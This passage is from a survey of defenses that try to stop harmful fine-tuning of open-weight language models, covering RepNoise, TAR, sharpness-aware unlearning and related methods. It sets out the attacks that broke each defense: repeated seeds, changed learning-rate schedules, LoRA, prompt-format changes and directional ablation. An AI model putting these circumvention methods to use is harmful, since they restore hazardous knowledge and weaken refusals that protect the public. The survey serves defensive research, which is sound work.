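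Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that monitoring and access controls do not apply once a model's weights are public, so the model's protection has to be in the weights themselves.

### What a defense has to do

Enough training can teach any model the missing material. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, therefore define success by cost. A defense works if the attacker would need more training steps than they can afford. They set four conditions:

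- Resistance: harmful training takes as many steps as possible to succeed.
- Stability: the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as before.
- Generalization: the defense also holds against harmful examples that the defender never used.
- Trainability: other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

TAR's developers require hazardous knowledge to stay low after an attack and general ability to stay high before one. They don't require the model to remain useful after an attack, because they regard that as the attacker's problem.

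Both teams consider only attackers who fine-tune, so their claims don't cover directional ablation or pruning, which had needed no training on hazardous text to restore the answers lost to RMU.

### RepNoise: making harmful activations look random

Rosati and colleagues wanted to stop people from training the chat version of Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. Their main tests cover 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime and animal abuse. These tests measure behaviour and do not use WMDP, so their results can't be converted into recovery fractions.

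They started from the idea that a model is easy to retrain when its layers still represent harmful text in an organised way. Simply raising the model's prediction error on harmful answers can leave that organisation in place. Let X be the text that enters the model, Z the activations it produces, and Y the output. Because the output depends on the text only through the activations, information theory gives the inequality

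$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

where I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition. If the activations carry no information about the text, they can't carry any about the right output either. The reverse doesn't hold. A defense can cut the link between activations and output while the activations still describe the text in full, and an attacker then only has to restore the link.

RepNoise therefore adds a noise term to the usual two. With the signs written out, training minimises

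$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term is the prediction error on safe answers. The last is the error on harmful answers to the same questions, and its minus sign means that training increases this error. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from normally distributed random noise. RepNoise applies this noise term at every layer, whereas RMU pushes activations towards one fixed vector at one layer. RepNoise skips the tokens that the harmful and safe versions share, so that the model can still process the question.

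In theory, each harmful text should produce activations that are indistinguishable from noise. In practice, Rosati and colleagues impose a weaker requirement. They compare a batch of activations with a batch of random samples using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is small when two sets of samples seem to come from the same distribution. If ten harmful texts each produced a fixed, distinct activation, and the ten activations looked like random draws as a group, the statistic would be small, but a later layer could still tell the texts apart. The derivation also leaves out some terms that affect how easily training can reach a harmful model. The derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

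The measurements suggest that RepNoise reduced the information about harmfulness in the model's representations but did not completely remove it. A linear probe for distinguishing harmful from harmless inputs was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and further harmful training did not restore its accuracy. But a plot of the last layer's activations still showed harmful and harmless texts as separate groups.

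RepNoise had to change the model's early layers to work. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying the defense, the finished model was as easy to corrupt as an undefended one. Freezing ten middle layers weakened the defense considerably.

### What RepNoise withstood

For the main test, they fine-tuned each model on either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier then estimated the probability that each of the model's replies to new questions was harmful. The table gives the average probability for the mildest attack and for the one with the most data and the highest learning rate.

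| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 2 chat | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Defense without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

RepNoise's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 across all six attacks in the main test. The version without the noise term gave some protection against the mildest attack and none against the strongest.

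The random network helps explain RepNoise's result, although Rosati and colleagues dismiss it as a poor control because any network trained on enough harmful text will start to imitate it. That network held no information about harm, yet training on 10,000 examples raised its score to 0.82. Missing information alone therefore can't explain why RepNoise stayed at 0.12. The defense must also have made this kind of training less effective, and that effect may disappear when the attacker trains differently.

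The random network also shows that a high score means the replies resemble harmful ones, not that they are useful. A network trained only on 10,000 short answers could hardly have given anyone expert help.

In their main test, Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise on the same examples that the attacker used, which they call the best case for a defense. They also withheld whole categories of harm from training and attacked with those. The scores stayed at or below 0.14, so the protection carried over to unfamiliar examples from the same collection.

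RepNoise reduced the model's general ability only slightly. The MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks, such as turning a description of a video game into structured data, as well as the original. However, it fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 88% for the original model. Most of the difference was due to partial refusals.

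### The breaks in the RepNoise paper

The appendix describes attacks that worked. Training on 10,000 examples at a higher learning rate than any in the main test raised the harmfulness score to 0.74, about the level of an undefended model after an attack. A second pass through the examples at the highest learning rate in the main test also defeated the defense. Anyone fine-tuning a model would ordinarily try both changes.

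The result also depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. With one alternative seed, RepNoise withstood three passes through the data at the highest original rate, but with another, a single pass defeated it. Rosati and colleagues used one seed for all their main results and say they did not report averages because the method was so sensitive. That sensitivity is a reason to report the averages, or at least the range, because an attacker can run the training several times and keep the run that works.

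The defense was also weak against harmful questions from a collection it had not been trained on. An attack with 100 such questions raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 questions from the defender's own collection left it at 0.06. When the researchers extended the defense with 230 more questions from the new collection, the score after the attack fell to 0.01. The defense therefore works where the defender has suitable examples, but an attacker needs only one kind of harmful text that the defender did not anticipate.

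In one case RepNoise did worse than no defense. Rosati and colleagues trained it on harmful questions and then attacked it with examples of toxic writing. The mildest attack raised the toxicity score to 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model.

They also report that RepNoise protects against fine-tuning on harmless-looking data, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Their figures give this little support. One test trained the models on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of their replies from 1 to 5. The original model's score rose from 1.02 to 4.2, and the RepNoise model's rose from 1.03 to 3.4, about three quarters as much. After training on a large set of ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model scored 2.13, worse than the original's 1.68.

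### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR's developers apply an initial safeguard to a model, then repeatedly simulate a fine-tuning attack, measure how well it worked, and adjust the pre-attack weights so that the attack works less well next time. They mainly used TAR to remove biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a separate model for each subject.

The initial safeguard, called Random Mapping, is a relative of RMU. Instead of using one random vector for all hazardous tokens, it assigns each token its own random vector r and trains the activation h to line up with it at every layer, by minimising

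$$1 - \frac{|h \cdot r|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

together with the prediction error on harmless text. The fraction is 1 when the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. This lowers the hazardous score but resists retraining hardly better than RMU does.

The resistance comes from the second stage, which has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the current model for 64 steps, on hazardous text or on a mixture of harmless and hazardous text. At points during this fine-tuning, the defender measures how well the copy does on hazardous text it was not fine-tuned on.

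In the outer loop, which trains the defense, TAR calculates which changes to the attacked copy's weights would make the attack less successful, and applies those changes to the weights from before the attack. This is an approximation, because calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much compute for a model of this size. TAR then discards the copy and starts the next round. The biology model went through 750 rounds.

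The procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here A is a simulated attack and A(θ) is the weights it produces. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when the unattacked model still handles harmless text well, and the two λ values set the weight of each goal. TAR's first term measures the model after an attacker has trained it for some time, whereas an ordinary unlearning loss measures the model as it is now.

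TAR can learn from attacks of different lengths using little more compute than a single attack takes, because a simulated attack of 64 steps also produces the model an attacker would have after 4 steps, 8 steps and so on.

### Why entropy and not cross-entropy

TAR's developers tried an L_TR that rewarded high prediction error on hazardous text, measured as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This raised the attacker's error only at the first simulated step, and the attack recovered immediately afterward.

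They then switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the possible tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i. TAR minimises −H, which pushes the attacked model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, entropy eventually reached its maximum at every simulated step.

An example suggests why the choice between cross-entropy and entropy matters, although the developers don't explain it this way. Suppose there are only four possible tokens. If the probability of the correct one falls from 1% to 0.0001%, the cross-entropy rises from 4.6 to 13.8, and it has no upper limit. A defender can therefore get a very large reward by making the model extremely wrong at the first step and neglecting the rest. Entropy can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, which it reaches when all four tokens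 are equally likely. Once entropy at the first step reaches that maximum, the defender can gain only by raising it at later steps.

In tests, the effect lasted much longer than the attacks simulated in training. During one attack on the biology model, the attacker's error stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, while the same attack on a model unlearned with LLMU succeeded in under 20. Simulating longer attacks during training kept the error high for longer, so a defender can get more resistance by using more computing power. The developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps after Qi and colleagues re-examined both TAR and RepNoise.

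The flat stretch shows that training makes slow progress from TAR's weights. It doesn't show that the weights no longer contain the knowledge.

### How much came back

TAR's developers ran many fine-tuning attacks on every model and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly before and after the attacks. The current version of their paper uses 26 biology attacks and the early version used 28, so the two biology columns are only roughly comparable.

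| Defense | Biology, current | Biology, early | Chemistry, early | Cybersecurity, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 31.2 → 57.7 | 27.5 → 44.6 | 29.5 → 39.9 |
| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 24.0 → 31.3 | 29.2 → 27.6 | 26.3 → 29.5 |

In the current biology figures, RMU lowered the model's score by 39.3 points, from 70.5 to 31.2, and the attacks raised it to 64.9, restoring 33.7 points, or 86% of the loss. TAR lowered the score by 42.4 points, and the attacks restored 7.1, or 17%. Most of these attacks trained the model on hazardous biology text, so part of RMU's 86% may be new learning, which makes TAR's low figure more impressive.

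TAR reduced general ability far more than RMU did. Accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed field fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 30% of its accuracy above chance. In the early version, the RMU model kept 65.8% on the same subjects. Llama-3-8B is already a small model, and a developer might reasonably decline to release one with this much damage.

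General damage to a model can make it look resistant, which may have happened with NPO. TAR's developers tested the parts of their method separately, and the results are evidence against that explanation for TAR.

| Version of the biology model | General knowledge | WMDP biology | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 → 61.6 | 79% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 → 35.5 | below zero |
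| Both, with a lower weight on resistance | 62.5 | 29.3 → 39.9 | 26% |
| Both, full TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 17% |

The model with a lower weight on resistance kept more general knowledge than the one with Random Mapping alone, but the attacks restored much less in it. The rehearsed attacks must therefore account for most of the resistance. Full TAR looks like a poor trade-off by comparison, because raising the weight lowered the score after attack by 4.7 points but reduced general knowledge by another 7.8 points.

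Oddly, the attacks lowered the score of the model trained only on simulated attacks, from 47.3% to 35.5%. Similarly, when an attack on full TAR fails to restore hazardous knowledge, it also leaves the model with little general knowledge. This fits the developers' rule that usefulness after an attack is the attacker's concern, but it could also hurt innocent users. The developers warn that fine-tuning could ruin a hospital's copy of the model if the hospital's training data happened to include text resembling the forget set.

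Fine-tuning the biology model on economics, an unrelated subject, raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% but its WMDP biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### The attack TAR had not rehearsed

TAR failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. People often prefer this kind of fine-tuning because it needs less memory than changing every weight, so the attack was also one of the easier ones to run.

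The average obscures this failure because only two of the 26 current biology attacks were parameter-efficient. Even if both had restored the full 70.5%, an average of 32.3% across the other 24 would give TAR's overall 35.2%. An attacker would use the attack that works, so the highest score matters more than the average for an open-weight model, and by that measure the TAR paper reported a break of its own defense.

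All the simulated attacks in TAR's training changed every weight, which probably explains the gap. This explanation is supported by the earlier failure of intermediate versions of TAR against a two-stage attack that combined harmless and hazardous text. When training did not include this attack, it raised the biology score to 58.7%. After the developers added a short version to training, the score after the full attack was 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

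They took this as evidence that they could patch individual weaknesses, and expected that future work could easily deal with parameter-efficient fine-tuning too. Their result does show that a defense can be patched against a known attack, and that the patch sometimes helps against other attacks. But a developer can only patch an open-weight model before release, so training has to simulate every important kind of attack by then. The defense's developers accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and present it as a supplement to other measures.

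### RepNoise in TAR's tests

TAR's developers also built a version meant to preserve refusals. Its training used the same two loops but rewarded the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The developers compared this version with other defenses, including RepNoise, by fine-tuning each model on about 540 harmful conversations and then trying to get harmful replies.

RepNoise showed no advantage over ordinary refusal training. The RepNoise model complied with 18.8% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 74.5% afterwards, while a refusal-trained Llama 3 model went from 14.7% to 72.5%. Circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, went from 1.4% to 84.8%. TAR ended lowest at 63.9%, but that is still poor protection, and it had started highest at 31.4%. TAR also scored 6.3 for conversation on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the refusal-trained model.

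The early version of the TAR paper, which still claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, already included the RepNoise comparison with the same figures. So the first outside evidence against RepNoise probably appeared when TAR was released, about 70 days after RepNoise.

The result is fairly weak evidence. The comparison included a RepNoise version of Llama 2 but no undefended Llama 2, so it doesn't show how much protection RepNoise added. The harmful conversations also came from a dataset that RepNoise had not been trained on, and Rosati and colleagues report in their appendix that the defense fails on such datasets. The result doesn't contradict their main table, but it does count against the claim in their abstract that RepNoise "is effective even when attackers have access to the weights", since people with the weights can choose their own training data.

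## The re-examination of RepNoise and TAR, and the authors' reply

On 10 December 2024, about 201 days after RepNoise and 131 days after TAR, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published the first full outside study of both defenses. They attacked the models that the two defense teams had released, starting with those teams' own attacks and changing as little as possible.

TAR held for less than 131 days. Its developers replaced their released biology model with a second version on 14 October, about 74 days after publishing the method, and Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first version by then. They also tested the second version and, at the developers' request, reported mainly on it.

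### What the defenses had promised to withstand

A security claim has to specify which attacks it covers. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, and buyers can plan for that. Qi and colleagues ask developers of defenses to be equally specific about which changes to the weights a defense should survive, and then to search that whole range for a successful attack.

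The comparison with safes is less encouraging for open-weight models than it sounds. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes is worth buying because an alarm can bring someone to it in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who is retraining a downloaded model, and if an attempt ruins the model, the attacker can start again from a fresh copy. A useful rating for a defense of these models would measure the total resources needed to break it, including those spent on failed attempts.

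Both teams had limited their claims to attackers who fine-tune. Rosati and colleagues also limited their main RepNoise tests to three learning rates. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the TAR paper, originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps.

Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within these limits. They reran the RepNoise attacks at the same three learning rates and ran their TAR attacks for 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number the developers had claimed. They also changed the prompt format and measured side effects. Because those tests involve no fine-tuning, they check the other half of each team's claim, that the model is safe and useful when released, rather than its resistance to attack.

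### Running the same attack again

The original code for attacking RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They kept the released model, data, settings and scoring method the same.

The results Rosati and colleagues reported fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues had admitted in their appendix that the outcome depended on the random seed, and the rerun showed that this was also true of their main results.

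For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks on the second biology model, again with five runs each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. Those figures were also within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The model had scored 28.1% before the attacks, and the original Llama 3 model scored 71.1%, so the recovery fraction in the best runs was at least 74%.

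Repetition helps an attacker a great deal. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five tries. A developer who runs it only once will usually see it fail and may conclude that the defense withstands it.

TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found two possible faults in it. A tool that prepared the data for several processors could put the examples back in a fixed order, or replace the tester's chosen seed with a default one. Either fault would have removed the variation that repeated runs are meant to reveal. If the simulated attacks in TAR's training also used that fixed order, the tests would have been easier still, because the model would have been trained to resist attacks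 that used the same sequence of examples.

### A different implementation of the same attack

Qi and colleagues then rewrote the attacks using a widely used training program from Hugging Face. The rewritten attacks made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently than the original code. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable and successful.

The original RepNoise code had a fault that probably weakened the attack. Programs that train on several texts at once pad the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, which they should ignore when calculating the prediction error. The original code counted the padding, along with the words of the question. If an example had 50 real tokens and 150 padding tokens, three quarters of the scored tokens would be padding. Qi and colleagues scored only the answers.

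According to the main text of the re-examination, the two sets of RepNoise runs differed only in the training program, but the appendix lists other differences. The researchers also corrected the error calculation, and they let the model choose its words partly at random when it answered the test questions, whereas the original code always took the most probable word. The comparison therefore shows that RepNoise is defeated by a standard, correctly written version of the attack, which an attacker would be likely to use, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

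The original RepNoise data also had problems. About 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it, and some examples had conflicting labels for whether an answer was safe. The effect of the overlap is hard to predict because both the defense and the attack involved training on test questions. Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets from the same collection, which didn't overlap with each other or with the defense's training data. The defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful after the attack. This was a fair test because RepNoise's developers claimed it worked only on harmful text of the kind used to train it.

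### Small changes to the configuration

One of the attacks that TAR's developers ran against it succeeded only sometimes. Qi and colleagues kept the same text and number of training steps, and changed only how the size of the steps varied over the run. The new attack took practically the same amount of computing and consistently restored most of the model's WMDP biology score.

They had found the change by looking at why the original attack failed. In its first few steps on the TAR model, the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the weights, became extremely large, and the model's prediction error rose sharply. They suspect that these oversized changes broke the model, so the attacker spent the rest of the run training a damaged copy. When they kept the early changes small, the spike largely disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero.

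A simple example shows how a defense could work this way. Suppose a model had a single weight θ, and its error on hazardous text was σθ²/2, where σ measures how sharply the error curves. A training step of size η changes the weight to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\sigma)\,\theta$$

If the curvature σ is 100 and the step size η is 0.1, each step multiplies θ by −9 and the error by 81. If η is 0.005, each step halves θ and training succeeds. Sharp curvature around the released weights therefore stops an attacker who uses the usual step size, but not one who takes smaller steps.

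Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, prove a general form of this rule. With several weights, each step is sure to reduce the error if

$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where σ_max is the sharpest curvature in any direction. Small steps can be slow if the error hardly curves in some other direction, so earlier defenses tried to increase the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest, called the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues show that a large ratio isn't enough, because the error can still fall quickly while the gradients are large. They conclude that a defense should also make the error on harmful text nearly flat around the released weights, so that a step in any direction gains the attacker little.

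By this standard, TAR's released model did badly because its gradients on hazardous text were enormous. The proof assumes an error surface shaped like a single smooth bowl, which no large language model has, so it supports Qi and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can choose the training settings, in which case a defense can't rely on the attacker choosing them badly.

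Qi and colleagues also repeated the parameter-efficient attack that TAR's developers had reported as a failure of their defense, and it succeeded again. They object that the TAR paper did not stress this result in its security claims. Of the 28 biology attacks in the TAR paper's first version, 20 applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same collection of text with different settings. An average over such a list depends heavily on how many similar attacks it includes.

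### The prompt format

The standard WMDP test presents questions without chat formatting and scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues added the markers that a chat model normally receives. The first TAR model then tended to write out an answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option it had chosen. They counted replies without a choice as wrong. The model scored above 45% in biology whether GPT-4o or the human readers judged the answers, compared with 24.0% on the standard test.

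This model, which no one had fine-tuned after its release, had kept more of its biology knowledge than the standard test detected. Łucki and colleagues had found the same problem with a refusal-trained model that seemed safe only in one prompt format.

The table gives biology accuracy in four formats, all scored by the letter with the highest probability.

| Prompt format | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
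|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With a start-of-text marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With chat markers | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one marker at the start of the text, which doesn't change the question, raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. Adding the chat markers lowered the undefended model's score by 15 to 23 points, although they can't have removed any knowledge from it. Letter probabilities are evidently a poor measure of what a model knows when it isn't about to answer with a letter.

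The second TAR model stayed near 25% in every format, including when GPT-4o or people read its answers. The developers had fixed this weakness.

In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that WMDP accuracy can be uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned something. They dropped that sentence from the conference version and kept the milder warning that one low score can't show that a model has unlearned something. That warning fits the evidence better, because the result comes from one model.

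### Damage the first tests missed

TAR's developers had reported that their biology model lost general knowledge, which they measured with MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a coherent sentence. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers and counted how many harmful requests each model answered.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
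|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The second TAR model lost about 11 points on MMLU and nearly all its ability to solve school arithmetic problems. It began many answers sensibly and then produced strings of unrelated words and code. Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the start-of-text marker and reported the better result, which favors TAR. With the marker, the second model scored zero on programming.

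Both TAR models also answered more harmful requests than the original Llama. Qi and colleagues think TAR's training may have partly erased Llama's earlier refusal training. A developer who used TAR to keep a model from teaching people about biological weapons would have made it more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

The second model had a further problem with ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and checked them by hand. They then measured the fluency of the answers with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They used perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

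$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where p_i is the probability that GPT-2 gave to token i. A perplexity of 16 means that GPT-2 was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. With the start-of-text marker, the second model's figure rose to 91.6.

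Perplexity measures fluency, not accuracy. A model that repeats one phrase can score very low, and in one format the first TAR model scored lower than the undefended model. But the second TAR model's answers were plainly gibberish, so a biology student could not have used it.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

Qi and colleagues use much the same test of removal as Deeb and Roger. If unlearning has removed information from a model, training the model on text without that information should not bring it back.

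After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions. One set of examples taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. Another set contained ordinary instructions and answers that earlier work had picked out as likely to weaken a model's refusals. Each attack used less than half the compute of the larger attack in the original RepNoise tests.

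Qi and colleagues put the test questions for the obedient-assistant experiment in the same format as the training examples, including an instruction to obey, and that instruction may partly explain the result. The ordinary instructions didn't tell the model to obey, so the result of training on them is better evidence. That result also counts against Rosati and colleagues' claim that RepNoise protects a model from harmless-looking training data.

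For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained the second model on biology text from the retain set, the material the model was supposed to keep. This restored most of its WMDP biology score but took nearly three times as much compute as their other new attack. They describe the text as irrelevant to biological weapons, but it was still biology, and harmless text from the same field had also been enough to undo RMU. TAR's developers had meanwhile found unwanted biology text in their retain data. If the text Qi and colleagues used still contained any of it, part of the gain could come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

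Another result in the appendix is harder to explain as new learning. The second TAR model had been trained to unlearn only biology, but its chemistry and cybersecurity scores had fallen too. Under some settings and seeds, training it on biology text restored all three scores. Biology text doesn't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is weaker evidence about the biology knowledge, because the other two subjects were not targets of the unlearning. But it suggests that much of TAR's effect was a general disruption of the model, which further training could repair.

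### What TAR's developers changed

TAR's developers first replied with the second model. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers explained that many biology-related texts had ended up in the first model's retain set, so part of TAR's training had pushed the model to preserve the kind of knowledge that the rest was meant to remove. The developers took these texts out and trained the model again.

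The correction explains the first model's unusual sensitivity to the prompt format, which the second model did not have. But it also caused the second model's garbled answers to ordinary biology questions. Li and colleagues faced the same trade-off with RMU and left harmless biology out of its retain set. The correction also didn't make the defense durable, since all the successful fine-tuning attacks described above targeted the second model.

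Tamirisa and colleagues also revised their paper and dropped the claim of 5,000 steps. In the new abstract, they say that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Their attacks now last 500 steps by default, and they repeat each one three times with different seeds. They also thank several of the Princeton and Google researchers for useful discussions.

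In the new tests, TAR still does far better than the other defenses. Its chemistry model averages 27.1% after the attacks and its cybersecurity model 28.6%, compared with 46.0% and 42.2% for the corresponding RMU models. The revised paper also acknowledges that TAR's resistance varies when attacks use some learning rates that were not included in its training.

These results are consistent with those of Qi and colleagues, whose attacks ran for twice as many steps. TAR may usually hold for 500 steps and often fail by 1,000. If so, the revised claim is much more accurate than the original but much less useful to a developer who wants to release a model's weights. Running 1,000 steps takes only twice the compute of running 500, and Qi and colleagues ran their 1,000-step attacks on four graphics processors.

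The revised abstract is still too broad because it refers to adversaries in general, while the paper reports weaknesses against some kinds of fine-tuning. Repeating each attack was an improvement, but the paper reports the average of the repeats, and Qi and colleagues had asked for the worst case. If three runs of an attack ended at 28%, 30% and 62%, the average would be 40%, but the attacker would keep the model that scored 62%.

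### Attacks without fine-tuning

Neither team had claimed protection against attackers who don't fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested attacks without fine-tuning on TAR and on SEAM, a later defense designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. On one set of harmful requests, a form of directional ablation raised compliance from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

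The same attack took a model with only ordinary refusal training from 13% to 85%, so TAR kept a substantial advantage in this test. The scoring favored the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack on every request and counted a success if any worked. Their figures for TAR are also uncertain, because on another set of requests one table gives 33% for this attack and another gives 77% for what should be the same experiment. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version of TAR to protect refusals, so the study doesn't show whether such attacks would recover biology knowledge from the released model.

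## Unlearning built to resist relearning, and the shared tests it met

TAR's resistance came from simulating attacks during training, which took a lot of computing power and left the model barely able to do school arithmetic. From early 2025, researchers looked for methods that needed less computing power to make unlearning withstand retraining. Other groups began testing many methods against the same attacks.

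### Flattening the loss around the released weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an older training technique that looks for weights whose close neighbors also do well. Fan, Jia and colleagues applied it to unlearning in February 2025. An attacker's first training steps move the weights only a short distance, so they tried to keep the model ignorant everywhere within that distance:

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right]$$

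Here L_unlearn is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and δ is any change to the weights no larger than ρ. TAR follows a simulated attacker for 64 steps, while SAM needs much less compute because it estimates the worst nearby change with one extra gradient calculation. Fan and colleagues reported that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning. But the training only covers changes up to size ρ, and an attacker can make larger ones.

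Two outside tests found little benefit from adding SAM. About a year after the SAM paper, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defenses by retraining the protected models and counting the steps until each scored 60% on WMDP biology. At the four faster learning rates, a model unlearned with NPO alone took 40 to 66 steps, and one unlearned with NPO and SAM took 43 to 73. These differences are mostly within the variation between random seeds. At the slowest rate, neither model reached 60% within 510 steps. The NPO model ended at 50.6% and the SAM model at 45.6%.

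Three months later, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that SAM sometimes slightly reduced how much knowledge an attack recovered, but it did so inconsistently and often reduced the model's general ability. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so neither was disinterested, but they used different attacks and both found only a small gain.

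### Nested forget sets and random noise

Layered Unlearning appeared in May 2025 and is meant to defend against attackers who have only part of the forgotten material. Suppose the forget set has three parts, A, B and C. The developer first trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. If an attacker later retrains the model on C, it may return to its state after the second stage, recovering C but not A or B.

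No stage trains the model to retain A without B and C, so there is less reason to expect protection against an attacker who has A. The design also offers no obvious protection against directional ablation, which requires none of the three. The method's developers reported better resistance to relearning for several unlearning methods. No outside group appears to have published a test of the method, and none of the shared tests described below includes it.

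*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (January 2025) introduced Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) and also reran Łucki and colleagues' attacks on RMU. During unlearning, RNA adds small random noise to the activations that the model is supposed to preserve on harmless text. An RMU model can break down when a harmless question contains a word from the forget set, and RNA makes the model more tolerant of such words. The "robustness" in the title refers mainly to this tolerance, not to resistance to relearning.

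About 20 months later, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, included eight RNA variants in a comparison of unlearning methods. The variants did not materially change the overall results. This outside evaluation of RNA examines how unlearning changes a model, but does not show whether an attacker could reverse the change.

### Changing the minor components

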